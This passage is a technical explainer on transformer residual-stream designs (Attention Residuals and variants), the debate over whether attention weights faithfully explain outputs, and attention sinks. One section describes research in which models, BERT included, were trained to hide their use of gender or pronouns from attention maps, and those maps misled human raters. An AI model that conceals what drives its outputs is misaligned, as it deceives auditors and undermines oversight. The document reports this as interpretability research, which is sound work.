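For example, suppose layer 4 has the query $(2, -1)$, and layer 3 has erased exactly what layer 1 wrote.

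| Source | Vector | After "norm" | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Depth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.117 |
| Layer 1 | (4, −4) | (1, −1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.865 |
| Layer 2 | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.016 |
| Layer 3 | (−4, 4) | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Layer 4 receives about $(3.5, -3.4)$, which is close to layer 1's output. In an ordinary transformer it would receive the sum, $(-1, -1)$, from which layer 1's output can't be recovered.

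This is still a lookup by content, because the query contains no layer number. If layer 2 had also written in the direction $(1, -1)$, it would have received the same weight as layer 1. A query can single out one layer only if that layer's outputs tend to point in a characteristic direction.

If the query is zero, all the scores are equal and the layer receives a plain average, which is the sum divided by the number of sources. The division makes no difference because each layer normalises its input. An ordinary transformer, which uses the sum, is therefore the special case in which every query is zero. The Kimi Team starts training with every query at zero, which it found necessary for stability.

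The lookup works separately at each position. It changes what a head can find at an earlier position, because the head's keys and values there can now come mostly from one early layer's output. The head still can't read anything its own layer or a deeper one computed at that position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the lookup also doesn't address where attention falls in the text.

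### Storing groups of layers

The full version of AttnRes has to keep every earlier layer's output while a token passes through the network. This adds memory use and communication between chips in large-scale training, where the software normally discards many outputs, recomputes them later and spreads the layers over many chips.

Block AttnRes reduces the storage by summing the outputs of each group of consecutive layers. A layer then attends to the embedding, the sum for each completed group and the partial sum for its own group. With groups of six, layer 20 attends to five vectors instead of 20: the embedding, the sums for layers 1–6, 7–12 and 13–18, and the output of layer 19.

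In the version built for large models, a layer can look up only the summed output of a group of earlier layers. For example, layer 20 can no longer look up layer 3 by itself, only the sum for layers 1–6. If layer 5 erased what layer 3 wrote, that sum doesn't contain it.

### Gains and costs

The Kimi Team trained ordinary, Block AttnRes and full AttnRes versions of models in five sizes, with 194 million to 528 million parameters active for each token. Both AttnRes versions had a lower prediction loss than the ordinary model at every size. At the largest size, the loss was 1.719 for the ordinary model, 1.693 for Block AttnRes and 1.692 for full AttnRes. The team had chosen the training settings to suit the ordinary models, which should slightly favour them in the comparison. It estimated from curves fitted to all five sizes that an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much computation to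 match Block AttnRes.

The main test used a model with 54 layers in nine groups and 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Block AttnRes scored higher than the ordinary version on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other, MMLU-Pro. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9 to 44.4. That is a difference of about 15 answers, since the test has only 198 questions. Gains on general knowledge were smaller, such as 73.5 to 74.6 on MMLU. The team suggests that access to earlier layers helps most with multi-step problems, which would fit this pattern.

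Block AttnRes added less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to the time needed to generate text. Raschka gives similar figures in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* and describes the improvement as consistent but small.

The full version, which keeps every output separate, can be much slower to train. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) report in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* that their 1-billion-parameter model trained at 23% of the speed of an ordinary transformer with standard software, and at 55% with purpose-written code.

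The Kimi Team also varied the design in its 436-million-parameter model to find out where the gain came from.

| What each layer can read | Loss |
|---|---|
| The ordinary sum | 1.766 |
| All earlier outputs, combined as in DenseFormer | 1.767 |
| The embedding and the last eight outputs | 1.764 |
| The embedding and the sum of all earlier outputs, kept separate | 1.757 |
| Sums over groups of four layers | 1.746 |
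| All earlier outputs, with the same depth weights for every token | 1.749 |
| All earlier outputs (full AttnRes) | 1.737 |
| The same, with a query computed from the current token | 1.731 |

Keeping only the embedding separate accounts for almost a third of the full version's gain. Fixed depth weights account for more than half, so looking up outputs by content provides only part of it. The Kimi Team attributes DenseFormer's lack of gain to its fixed coefficients, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the team's own version with fixed weights improved. Access to distant layers seems to matter, since reading only the last eight outputs and the embedding hardly helped.

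### What the layers read

In the same model, which has 16 attention layers and 16 MLP layers, each layer gave the most weight to the output just before it. Some layers also read from much further back. For example, the fourth attention layer gave noticeable weight to early sources.

The embedding kept some weight throughout the model, especially in the inputs to attention layers. MLP layers put more of their weight on recent outputs. Attention layers may use the embedding because many heads depend on which token is at a position, as induction heads do when they copy it. The embedding provides that information directly, without anything that later layers added.

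With AttnRes, the size of layer outputs in the 48-billion-parameter model grew within each group of layers and dropped at the start of the next, instead of growing through the whole model. The training gradients were also more even across layers, whereas in the ordinary model they were much larger in the earliest ones.

### Variants and the faults they address

AttnRes applies the same depth weights to the whole vector, so a layer can't take information about grammar from layer 5 and about a name from layer 12. Luo and colleagues cut the query and every output into slices and give each slice its own softmax, which adds no parameters. With eight slices, the loss of their 350-million-parameter model fell from 2.876 to 2.848, but the improvement at 1 billion parameters was only 0.005. On the same training text, which was rich in science and code, models with 16 slices did worse than those with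 one. In a separate test with 1 billion parameters on other text, 16 slices beat one, with a loss of 3.173 compared with 3.270, but four or eight did better still. The Kimi Team had also tried 16 slices, found that this hurt, and concluded that a layer's output is relevant as a whole. That may be too general a conclusion from one number of slices. Slicing also gives the coordinates of the stream a meaning they don't have in an ordinary transformer, because coordinates in the same slice share depth weights.

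Another limitation is that each output serves as both key and value, whereas an attention head computes the two separately. *Dual Attention Residuals* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) maintains two streams and uses each to provide the keys for the other. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss to 2.739, compared with 2.785 for AttnRes. But part of the gain comes from having a second stream, since every two-stream version tested beat AttnRes, including one in which each stream used its own keys. Giving single-stream AttnRes a separate value matrix for each source made it worse.

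If a model stores the whole running stream after each layer, neighbouring entries are nearly identical, and a softmax can't separate them well. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) therefore store only the change each layer made. They report 1.7–8.2% lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) in models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. They describe AttnRes as storing the running stream, but the Kimi Team's formula already uses individual layer outputs, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

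The method can also be added to a trained model. In their work on slices, Luo and colleagues kept the ordinary stream of an 8-billion-parameter model and added a lookup that contributed nothing at first. After further training on about 10 billion tokens, the model scored 50.2% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 47.0% for a copy trained the same way without the lookup. The two models scored nearly the same on a harder mathematics test and on coding.

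*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) addresses the space needed to keep every output at full width. A low-rank description replaces a long vector with a few numbers, each multiplying a shared direction. For example, storing an output as 64 numbers instead of 4,096 would take one sixty-fourth of the space but lose anything outside the 64 shared directions.

The storage can also have a fixed size. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, treat the whole problem as one of reading and writing memory. In their terms, an ordinary transformer overwrites one vector with a new sum, while AttnRes appends to a list. Their own design keeps the residual stream $x$ and adds a matrix $M$ that later layers can query, much like the matrix in linear attention but built up over layers instead of tokens:

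$$\text{input to the next layer} = x + Mq, \qquad M = \arg\min_{M'} \sum_i \lVert v_i - M' k_i \rVert^2.$$

The model computes the query $q$ and the keys $k_i$ from the stream. At each write, the method updates the exact solution for the best matrix, with added terms for forgetting and for keeping the matrix small, whereas the delta rule only moves towards the best matrix. An exact method is practical here because layers have to run one after another anyway.

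Exactness mattered little. In models with 400 million parameters, the design lowered perplexity by 0.78 compared with an ordinary transformer, and replacing the exact solution with simple additive writes reduced that improvement by only 0.07. Storing the running stream instead of each layer's output reduced it by 0.33, which supports the idea behind storing changes. When layers received only what they looked up, without the ordinary stream, the model did worse than an ordinary transformer, so a lookup that is useful as a supplement to the stream can still be a poor replacement for it. AttnRes replaces the sum, but it starts training with an equal average of everything, so it never has to work without the information in the sum.

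### Independent tests

Researchers outside Moonshot AI have mostly confirmed that AttnRes improves on the plain sum. The table converts perplexities to losses so the differences are comparable.

| Test | Version | Change in loss from AttnRes |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Block | −0.012 |
| Yu and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Block or full not specified | −0.029 |
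| González-Martínez and colleagues, 400 million | Block | −0.049 |
| González-Martínez and colleagues, 1.5 billion | Block | −0.023 |
| Luo and colleagues, 1 billion, text rich in science and code | Full | −0.134 |
| Luo and colleagues, 1 billion, ordinary web text | Full | +0.105 |

González-Martínez and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which makes their results especially useful. At 400 million parameters, their Block AttnRes model reached a perplexity of 12.12, better than the full version's 12.35. If finer access to earlier layers were the main source of the gain, the full version should have done better, as it did in the Kimi Team's smaller models.

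The clearest negative result, in the last row of the table, is on web text, where AttnRes helped Luo and colleagues' smallest model but made the two larger ones worse than ordinary transformers. However, those runs initialized the queries randomly instead of at zero, which the Kimi Team had warned against. The runs on science and code started from zero, but they were very short. Judging by the batch size and number of steps, the 1-billion-parameter model saw only about 0.66 billion tokens, while Yu and colleagues trained a model of that size on 50 billion. So neither the large gain nor the large loss is a good guide to longer training.

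*AttnRes-50*, an adaptation for image recognition, also reports negative findings, but from a small convolutional network with one training run per version. However, another developer has adopted Block AttnRes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses it with groups of eight layers.

### What the gains imply for ordinary transformers

Models predict text better when they can weight earlier outputs differently, which suggests that plain addition loses something. These results don't establish that an ordinary model fails at particular lookups. AttnRes also evens out the gradients and limits the growth of the stream, and either effect could improve training even if no layer needed to retrieve a specific earlier result. The gain from separating out only the embedding also suggests that models can improve without such retrieval, because that version gives no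 access to individual layers.

The depth weights also don't show how an ordinary transformer uses its stream. A model trained with AttnRes can give an old output almost no weight, so it has less need to erase that output. Layers in an ordinary model read the sum of earlier outputs, so they may learn to write in separate directions or cancel old content. The two kinds of model could therefore divide the same work among their layers quite differently.

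This difference allows a test of why layers in ordinary models cancel each other's outputs. If they do so mainly to clear the stream, adjacent layers should oppose each other less in a model with full AttnRes than in an ordinary model trained on the same data. If the opposition is just as strong, clearing the stream is unlikely to be its main purpose, and rejecting wrong guesses or limiting confidence would be better explanations.

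## Do attention weights explain a model's output?

Attention weights are easy to record and plot, and people often read them as explanations. For example, if a model classifies a film review as negative and gives most of its attention to "waste", they may conclude that "waste" caused the classification. From 2019 onwards, several groups of researchers tested such conclusions. They disagreed about what the results meant, partly because they used the word "explanation" differently.

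### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a model labels short biographies as physician or surgeon, and relies heavily on whether the text says "Ms." or "Mr." An explanation that highlights the word "medicine" would be plausible but not faithful, while one that highlights "Ms." would be faithful even though it reveals a bad reason for the decision.

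If attention weights are faithful explanations, words with high weights should influence the output more than words with low weights. Testing this requires another measure of influence, and every such measure is open to dispute.

Researchers sometimes conflate faithfulness and plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, call attention weights faithful if they fall mostly on words that a human reader would consider relevant to the task. That definition is closer to plausibility. Under it, weights that correctly showed a model's reliance on "Ms." would count as unfaithful.

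### Agreement with other measures of importance

Most of the 2019 experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In the main model that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each of the $T$ words. For a task with two classes, the model's output is

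$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t\Big),$$

where $a_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$, $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Because the LSTM has read the whole text, each $h_t$ can contain information about any word in it.

Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which deletes the word and measures how far the output moves. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$:

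$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows averages for some of the tasks, with a range where the two classes differed. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention.

| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
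|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Attention in the LSTM is therefore only loosely related to importance. This may be because each $h_t$ in the LSTM mixes information from several words, so a weight on $h_t$ is not a weight on word $t$ alone. The values in the last column are higher, and there the model processes words separately, so each weight applies to a single word.

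Long texts contain many words that hardly matter, and their arbitrary order could lower $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem, but pointed out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed much better with each other than with attention, even though the same noise should affect them. They couldn't rule out that attention agrees strongly with these rankings on just the few most important words.

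### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also tested whether changing the weights would change the output. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times, keeping the vectors $h_t$ the same. The output often barely changed, even when one word had received a large share of the attention. In a negative review containing "what a waste of time", the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

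They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones without changing the output of a text classifier by more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the review, the new weights favoured "was" over "waste", and the prediction was effectively the same. The clearest exception was patients the model had predicted to be diabetic. For them, moving the attention usually did change the output, probably because a few words in the record clearly indicated the diagnosis.

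Tutek and Šnajder explain how such different weights can give the same output. If $b$ is a constant that the classifier adds to its score, then, since the weights sum to 1,

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t + b = \sum_t a_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t + b).$$

Each term in brackets is the score the model would give if all its attention went to that position. If the scores are similar, the attention weights hardly affect the output. In this example with invented scores, most of the attention moves from the first position to the second.

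| Scores at the three positions | Probability with weights 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Probability with weights 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 2.8, 2.9 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| 3.0, 0, 0 | 0.937 | 0.537 |

The first row would pass Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01. Tutek and Šnajder found a similar result in a classifier of news articles, where a single position gave an average probability of 0.887. They then trained a version with a penalty that kept each $h_t$ close to the original vector for its word, and the average fell to 0.615. Shuffling the weights now lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, so the model's output had become more dependent on where its attention went. The score with unshuffled weights fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. On the long film reviews, a single position gave only 0.625 even without the penalty, so this explanation fits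 some tasks better than others.

### Removing the words with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, checking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the output, regardless of which words those vectors represent. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. Some models applied attention to words, while others summarised each sentence before applying attention to the sentences.

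To remove an item, the researchers set its weight to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the first item from weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, leaves 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Removing the highest-weighted item nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but often only slightly more, even when the weights differed by 0.4. For 84–90% of texts, neither removal changed the class predicted by the main sentence-based models.

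Removing one item may not change a decision that several sentences support. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed. They repeated this with items ranked by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. With a good ranking, the class should change after few removals.

Ranking by attention usually did better than a random order but worse than ranking by the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models whose vectors mixed information from several words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the decision for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention was. Models that applied attention to hundreds of words often kept their decision until a large fraction of the items had been removed, so even a correct ranking would have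 given a long explanation. Models whose vectors contained no information about neighbouring words needed far fewer removals, and for them attention did about as well as the gradient.

The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, which measures how changing each attention weight would affect the decision that the test tries to flip. An attention weight doesn't measure what the classifier will do with the vector. This advantage doesn't make attention weights a reliable ranking of importance, however, because ranking items by the gradient often produced smaller sets that were enough to change the decision.

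### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters. Their success was unsurprising, because they could adjust the weight of every word, with an average of 179 words in a long film review, and had to preserve only one output. They hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights.

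Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

1. **Equal weights.** They trained the LSTM with the same weight for every word. If it does just as well, the task doesn't need attention and can't show whether attention explains anything. On two news tasks, the F1 score fell by less than one point, so they dropped those tasks.
2. **Random seeds.** They trained the model eight times from different starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film reviews, they stayed similar. For hospital records without diabetes, they already varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.
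3. **Weights as a guide.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too.
4. **A trained adversary.** They trained a second LSTM to match the first one's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this had to work with a single set of parameters for all texts.

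The table gives F1 scores for the tests with equal and borrowed weights.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
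| Separate words, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights weren't arbitrary. But adversarial models could still be trained to produce similar outputs with different weights. On long reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906 and outputs that differed from the original model's by an average of only 0.014, while its weights had a divergence of 0.405 from the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation of a decision, although Jain and Wallace's method had made the weights seem easier to change than they were.

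"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that the adversary's weights were not an equally good alternative because they worked poorly as a guide for a simpler model. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an adversarial LSTM can move information about "waste" to the position of "was" and then attend there. The simpler model can't find that information at "was", so the adversary's weights point it to the wrong word, even though they may correctly show where the adversary reads. The test therefore measures whether weights pick out informative words, not whether they are faithful to the model that produced them. On the diabetes task, the adversary was also a worse classifier than the original, with an F1 score of 0.690, which may partly explain why its weights were a poor guide.

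### Whether alternative weights refute an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides one possible explanation of a model's output, so finding another doesn't make it false. Jain and Wallace had considered a similar reply, that the weights might point to sufficient evidence without listing all of it. They thought that, in that case, a model should highlight all plausible explanations.

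Whether alternative weights refute an explanation depends on what the explanation is meant to cover. If it is only a description of which vectors the model combined and in what proportions, the recorded weights are correct by definition. Similarly, if someone got 10 by adding 7 and 3, that is still how they got it, even though 6 and 4 also add up to 10. For the same reason, a second model with different weights and the same outputs doesn't show that an account of the first model is wrong.

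A stronger explanation is that the model classified the review as negative *because* it attended to the word "waste". This implies that the output would have been different if the attention had gone elsewhere, but the shuffling experiment shows that for many texts it wouldn't have been. No trained model would produce the shuffled weights, but that matters less here because the explanation is about what this model would do if its attention changed. Ablation also puts a model into states that it wouldn't reach by itself.

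People who look at attention maps usually want to know whether the word "waste" itself caused the output. Alternative weights can't show this because the LSTM may have spread information about "waste" to every position. In that case, the output would stay the same wherever the attention goes but would change if someone deleted the word from the text. Comparing attention with leave-one-out importance gives more direct evidence, and the two were only weakly correlated. Those weak correlations are therefore a better argument against reading attention maps as explanations than the alternative weights are, and Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't dispute them.

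### Models trained to hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models to give little attention to certain words while still using them. One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with labels based entirely on the pronouns. One of the models was BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. Without the pronouns, it reached 72.8% accuracy. With the pronouns included, training reduced the average attention they received, by the researchers' measure, from 81% to less than 0.001%. BERT was still 99.9% accurate, so it must have been using them.

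Accuracy also held up in most of the other tasks, but two simpler models lost much of theirs when they had to hide their use of an entire film review. The successful models used several methods, such as carrying the information at other positions.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed attention maps to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced predictions of a person's occupation. With ordinary attention maps, the students said yes for 66% of the predictions. With maps from the model trained to hide its use of gender, they said yes for none, and they rated these maps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 compared with 3.00 out of 4). The maps that hid gender's influence were therefore plausible but not faithful explanations. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's also concealed the influence of gender, but the students rated them 1.00 for trustworthiness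 because the maps often put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three raters is a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

An auditor therefore can't rely on attention maps from a developer who might have a reason to conceal something. The experiment doesn't show that models learn to hide words when nobody trains them to. However, attention can be unfaithful even when nobody intends to deceive. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) found that training can produce models that classify accurately while their attention fails to identify the part of the input that determines the answer.

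### The direction of a word's influence

An attention weight can't be negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the output from one that counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this into a test. They took the input item $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, removed or masked it, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

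$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}.$$

If an item's weight is positive, removing the item should lower the model's confidence, so $\Delta C$, the drop in confidence, should be positive. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70, $\Delta C$ is 0.20 and the explanation passes. If confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.95, $\Delta C$ is −0.05, which counts as a violation because the highlighted item was holding the prediction back.

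They also multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, and tested which part of the gradient helped. The table shows the share of violations.

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
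| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In one review that a model classified as negative, raw attention couldn't distinguish "good service" from "horrible garbage". Both phrases were important, but they pushed the prediction in opposite directions. Established tests of faithfulness didn't detect such errors because they mostly measure the size of an effect rather than its direction.

People most often use an attention map to point to evidence *for* the output. Saying that the weights show only importance, not support, would give up that use. The success of the combined measure is less surprising than it looks, because a gradient estimates the effect of a small change, which is related to what the removal test measures.

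Attention weights can also be misleading in language models. The copy suppression head in GPT-2 small attends strongly to the word it suppresses, so its attention map looks like that of a copying head.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to repair attention-based explanations. One multiplies each weight by the length of the vector the head takes from that position, so a vector of zeros counts for nothing even if its weight is high. But neither weights nor lengths can be negative, so their product still can't show the direction of a position's effect. A version of this method was among the worst in Liu and colleagues' test. *Order in the Court* also cites a more basic objection from Bastings and Filippova, who ask why attention needs to be faithful when other measures of word importance already exist.

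### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, so there is no single set of weights to inspect. Serrano and Smith examined only the last attention layer of their models and warned that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently. Their main test also doesn't transfer directly to language models, because changing the top choice from "big" to "large" would count as a flipped decision even though almost nothing had changed.

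The existence of alternative weights does carry over, and simple counting shows when. Suppose a head averages $T$ values with $d_v$ entries each. A change in its weights leaves the head's output exactly the same if it satisfies $d_v$ equations, one for each entry, plus one more to keep the sum of the weights at 1. There are therefore at least

$$T - d_v - 1$$

independent ways to change the weights without any effect, provided the changes are small enough to keep every weight positive. For a head with 128-dimensional values and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 871. In the three-token example "Mary said she", where values had two entries, the number is zero, and only one set of weights gives the head's output. In the 2019 classifiers, only the final score had to stay the same, which leaves 177 ways for a review of 179 words. A transformer's weights can also change in ways that affect a head's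 output but not the model's prediction, so these counts are lower limits.

The finding that some models work nearly as well with equal weights is less likely to carry over to transformers. An LSTM moves information between words before attention begins, whereas in a transformer only the attention layers can do that. Making every head's weights equal would prevent the model from selecting which words it takes information from, and would remove the matching that induction heads depend on.

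The gap between a vector and its word carries over, since each attention layer passes on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Some evidence suggests that more layers make the problem worse. When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights of a three-layer LSTM on long film reviews, the F1 score fell by 1.4 points, compared with 13.4 for a single-layer LSTM. Liu and colleagues also found more violations as they added layers to their classifiers. But their transformers answered questions about images, so their figures don't show how often attention gets the direction wrong in a model that generates text.

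*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of attention failing to explain a difference in behavior. The researchers told a language model not to use a particular word and compared cases where it obeyed with cases where it used the word anyway. When the pressure to use the word was high, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction an attention weight of 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

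Individual heads can give a clearer picture. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the output did depend on where certain heads attended, but Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on the QK circuits to establish this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers need to check with methods such as ablation.

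## Why can a high attention weight mislead in a deep transformer?

An attention weight doesn't indicate the size or content of the vector that the head copies from a position. In a deep transformer, heads in earlier layers may have added information from other words to that position, so a reader can credit the wrong word even when the weight strongly affects the output.

### Large weights on small vectors

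Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a position's contribution by the length of its weighted vector,

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert,$$

where $W_{OV}\, x_j$ is what the head copies from position $j$. The table shows an invented example with two positions.

| Position | Attention weight | Copied vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
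|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.27, 0.36) | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.1 | (8, −6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 |

The second position gets a ninth of the first one's weight but contributes more than twice as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT's input has a special separator token after each paragraph, and earlier studies had found that many heads attend strongly to it. The new measure showed that these heads copy little from it. The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of the copied vector was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so short vectors largely cancelled out the separator's high weights.

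Heads also copied shorter vectors from common words. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of the copied vector but only 0.06 with the attention weight, so a map of the weights would not show this difference. In a German-to-English translation model, pairing words by the length of the contribution was more accurate than by attention weight.

However, the lengths of the contributions don't show whether they cancel. If a head gives weights of 0.5 to the vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, each contribution has a length of 1.5, but they sum to zero, so the head writes nothing.

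### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the extreme case of a large weight on a small vector. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently gets the most attention in 98% of heads. This first token is often a special start-of-text token with no meaning of its own.

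Suppose a head gives 0.97 of its attention to a sink that it copies nothing from, and 0.03 to the word "Paris". Everything the head writes comes from "Paris", even though it looks from the attention map as if the head ignores that word.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how a sink forms:

1. An early MLP layer writes very large numbers into a few coordinates of the residual stream at certain tokens, typically the first. Researchers call these massive activations.
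2. The stream carries these numbers through the middle layers.
3. Normalisation divides the vector by its overall size. Because a few coordinates dominate, the result is almost the same for every text, and so is the key.
4. In some heads, the queries align better with this fixed key than with other keys, so these heads attend to the sink.

Measurements fit this account. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token increases sharply at about layer 2, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the length of that token's vector increases sharply in the same layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer instead of building up gradually.

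*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are shorter than those of other tokens, despite the huge numbers in the stream. The key scores highly because of its direction. A dot product equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so for the same query, a key of length 4 with a cosine of 0.8 scores more than three times as high as a key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1. The short value keeps the head's output small even when the attention weight is high.

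Researchers still disagree about the first step. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an explanation used in other 2026 work holds for only a few models. It proposes that a single coordinate of the MLP layer's input triggers massive activations when it passes a threshold.

Sinks may exist because they give a head a way to do almost nothing, even though its attention weights must sum to 1. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start-of-text token the shortest, so the head writes a lot when it attends to an apostrophe and little otherwise.

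Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads keep deep models from mixing positions until their vectors become too similar. If so, sinks should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the start-of-text token an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. In small models that the researchers trained, sinks hardly formed when the training texts were 128 tokens long but became common with longer texts.

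The researchers also changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect in Gemma 7B. The effect spread much more widely when they removed the start-of-text token. But removing this token can disrupt a model in other ways. In one of their small models, which had always seen the token first during training, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could therefore come from a general malfunction.

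**Models without sinks.** *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) gives heads another way to do nothing. Each head multiplies its result by gate values between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. Models with these gates showed no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites figures for a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Reducing massive activations doesn't always remove the sink. When the heads shared one gate value, massive activations shrank, but the first token still received 30.1% of attention.

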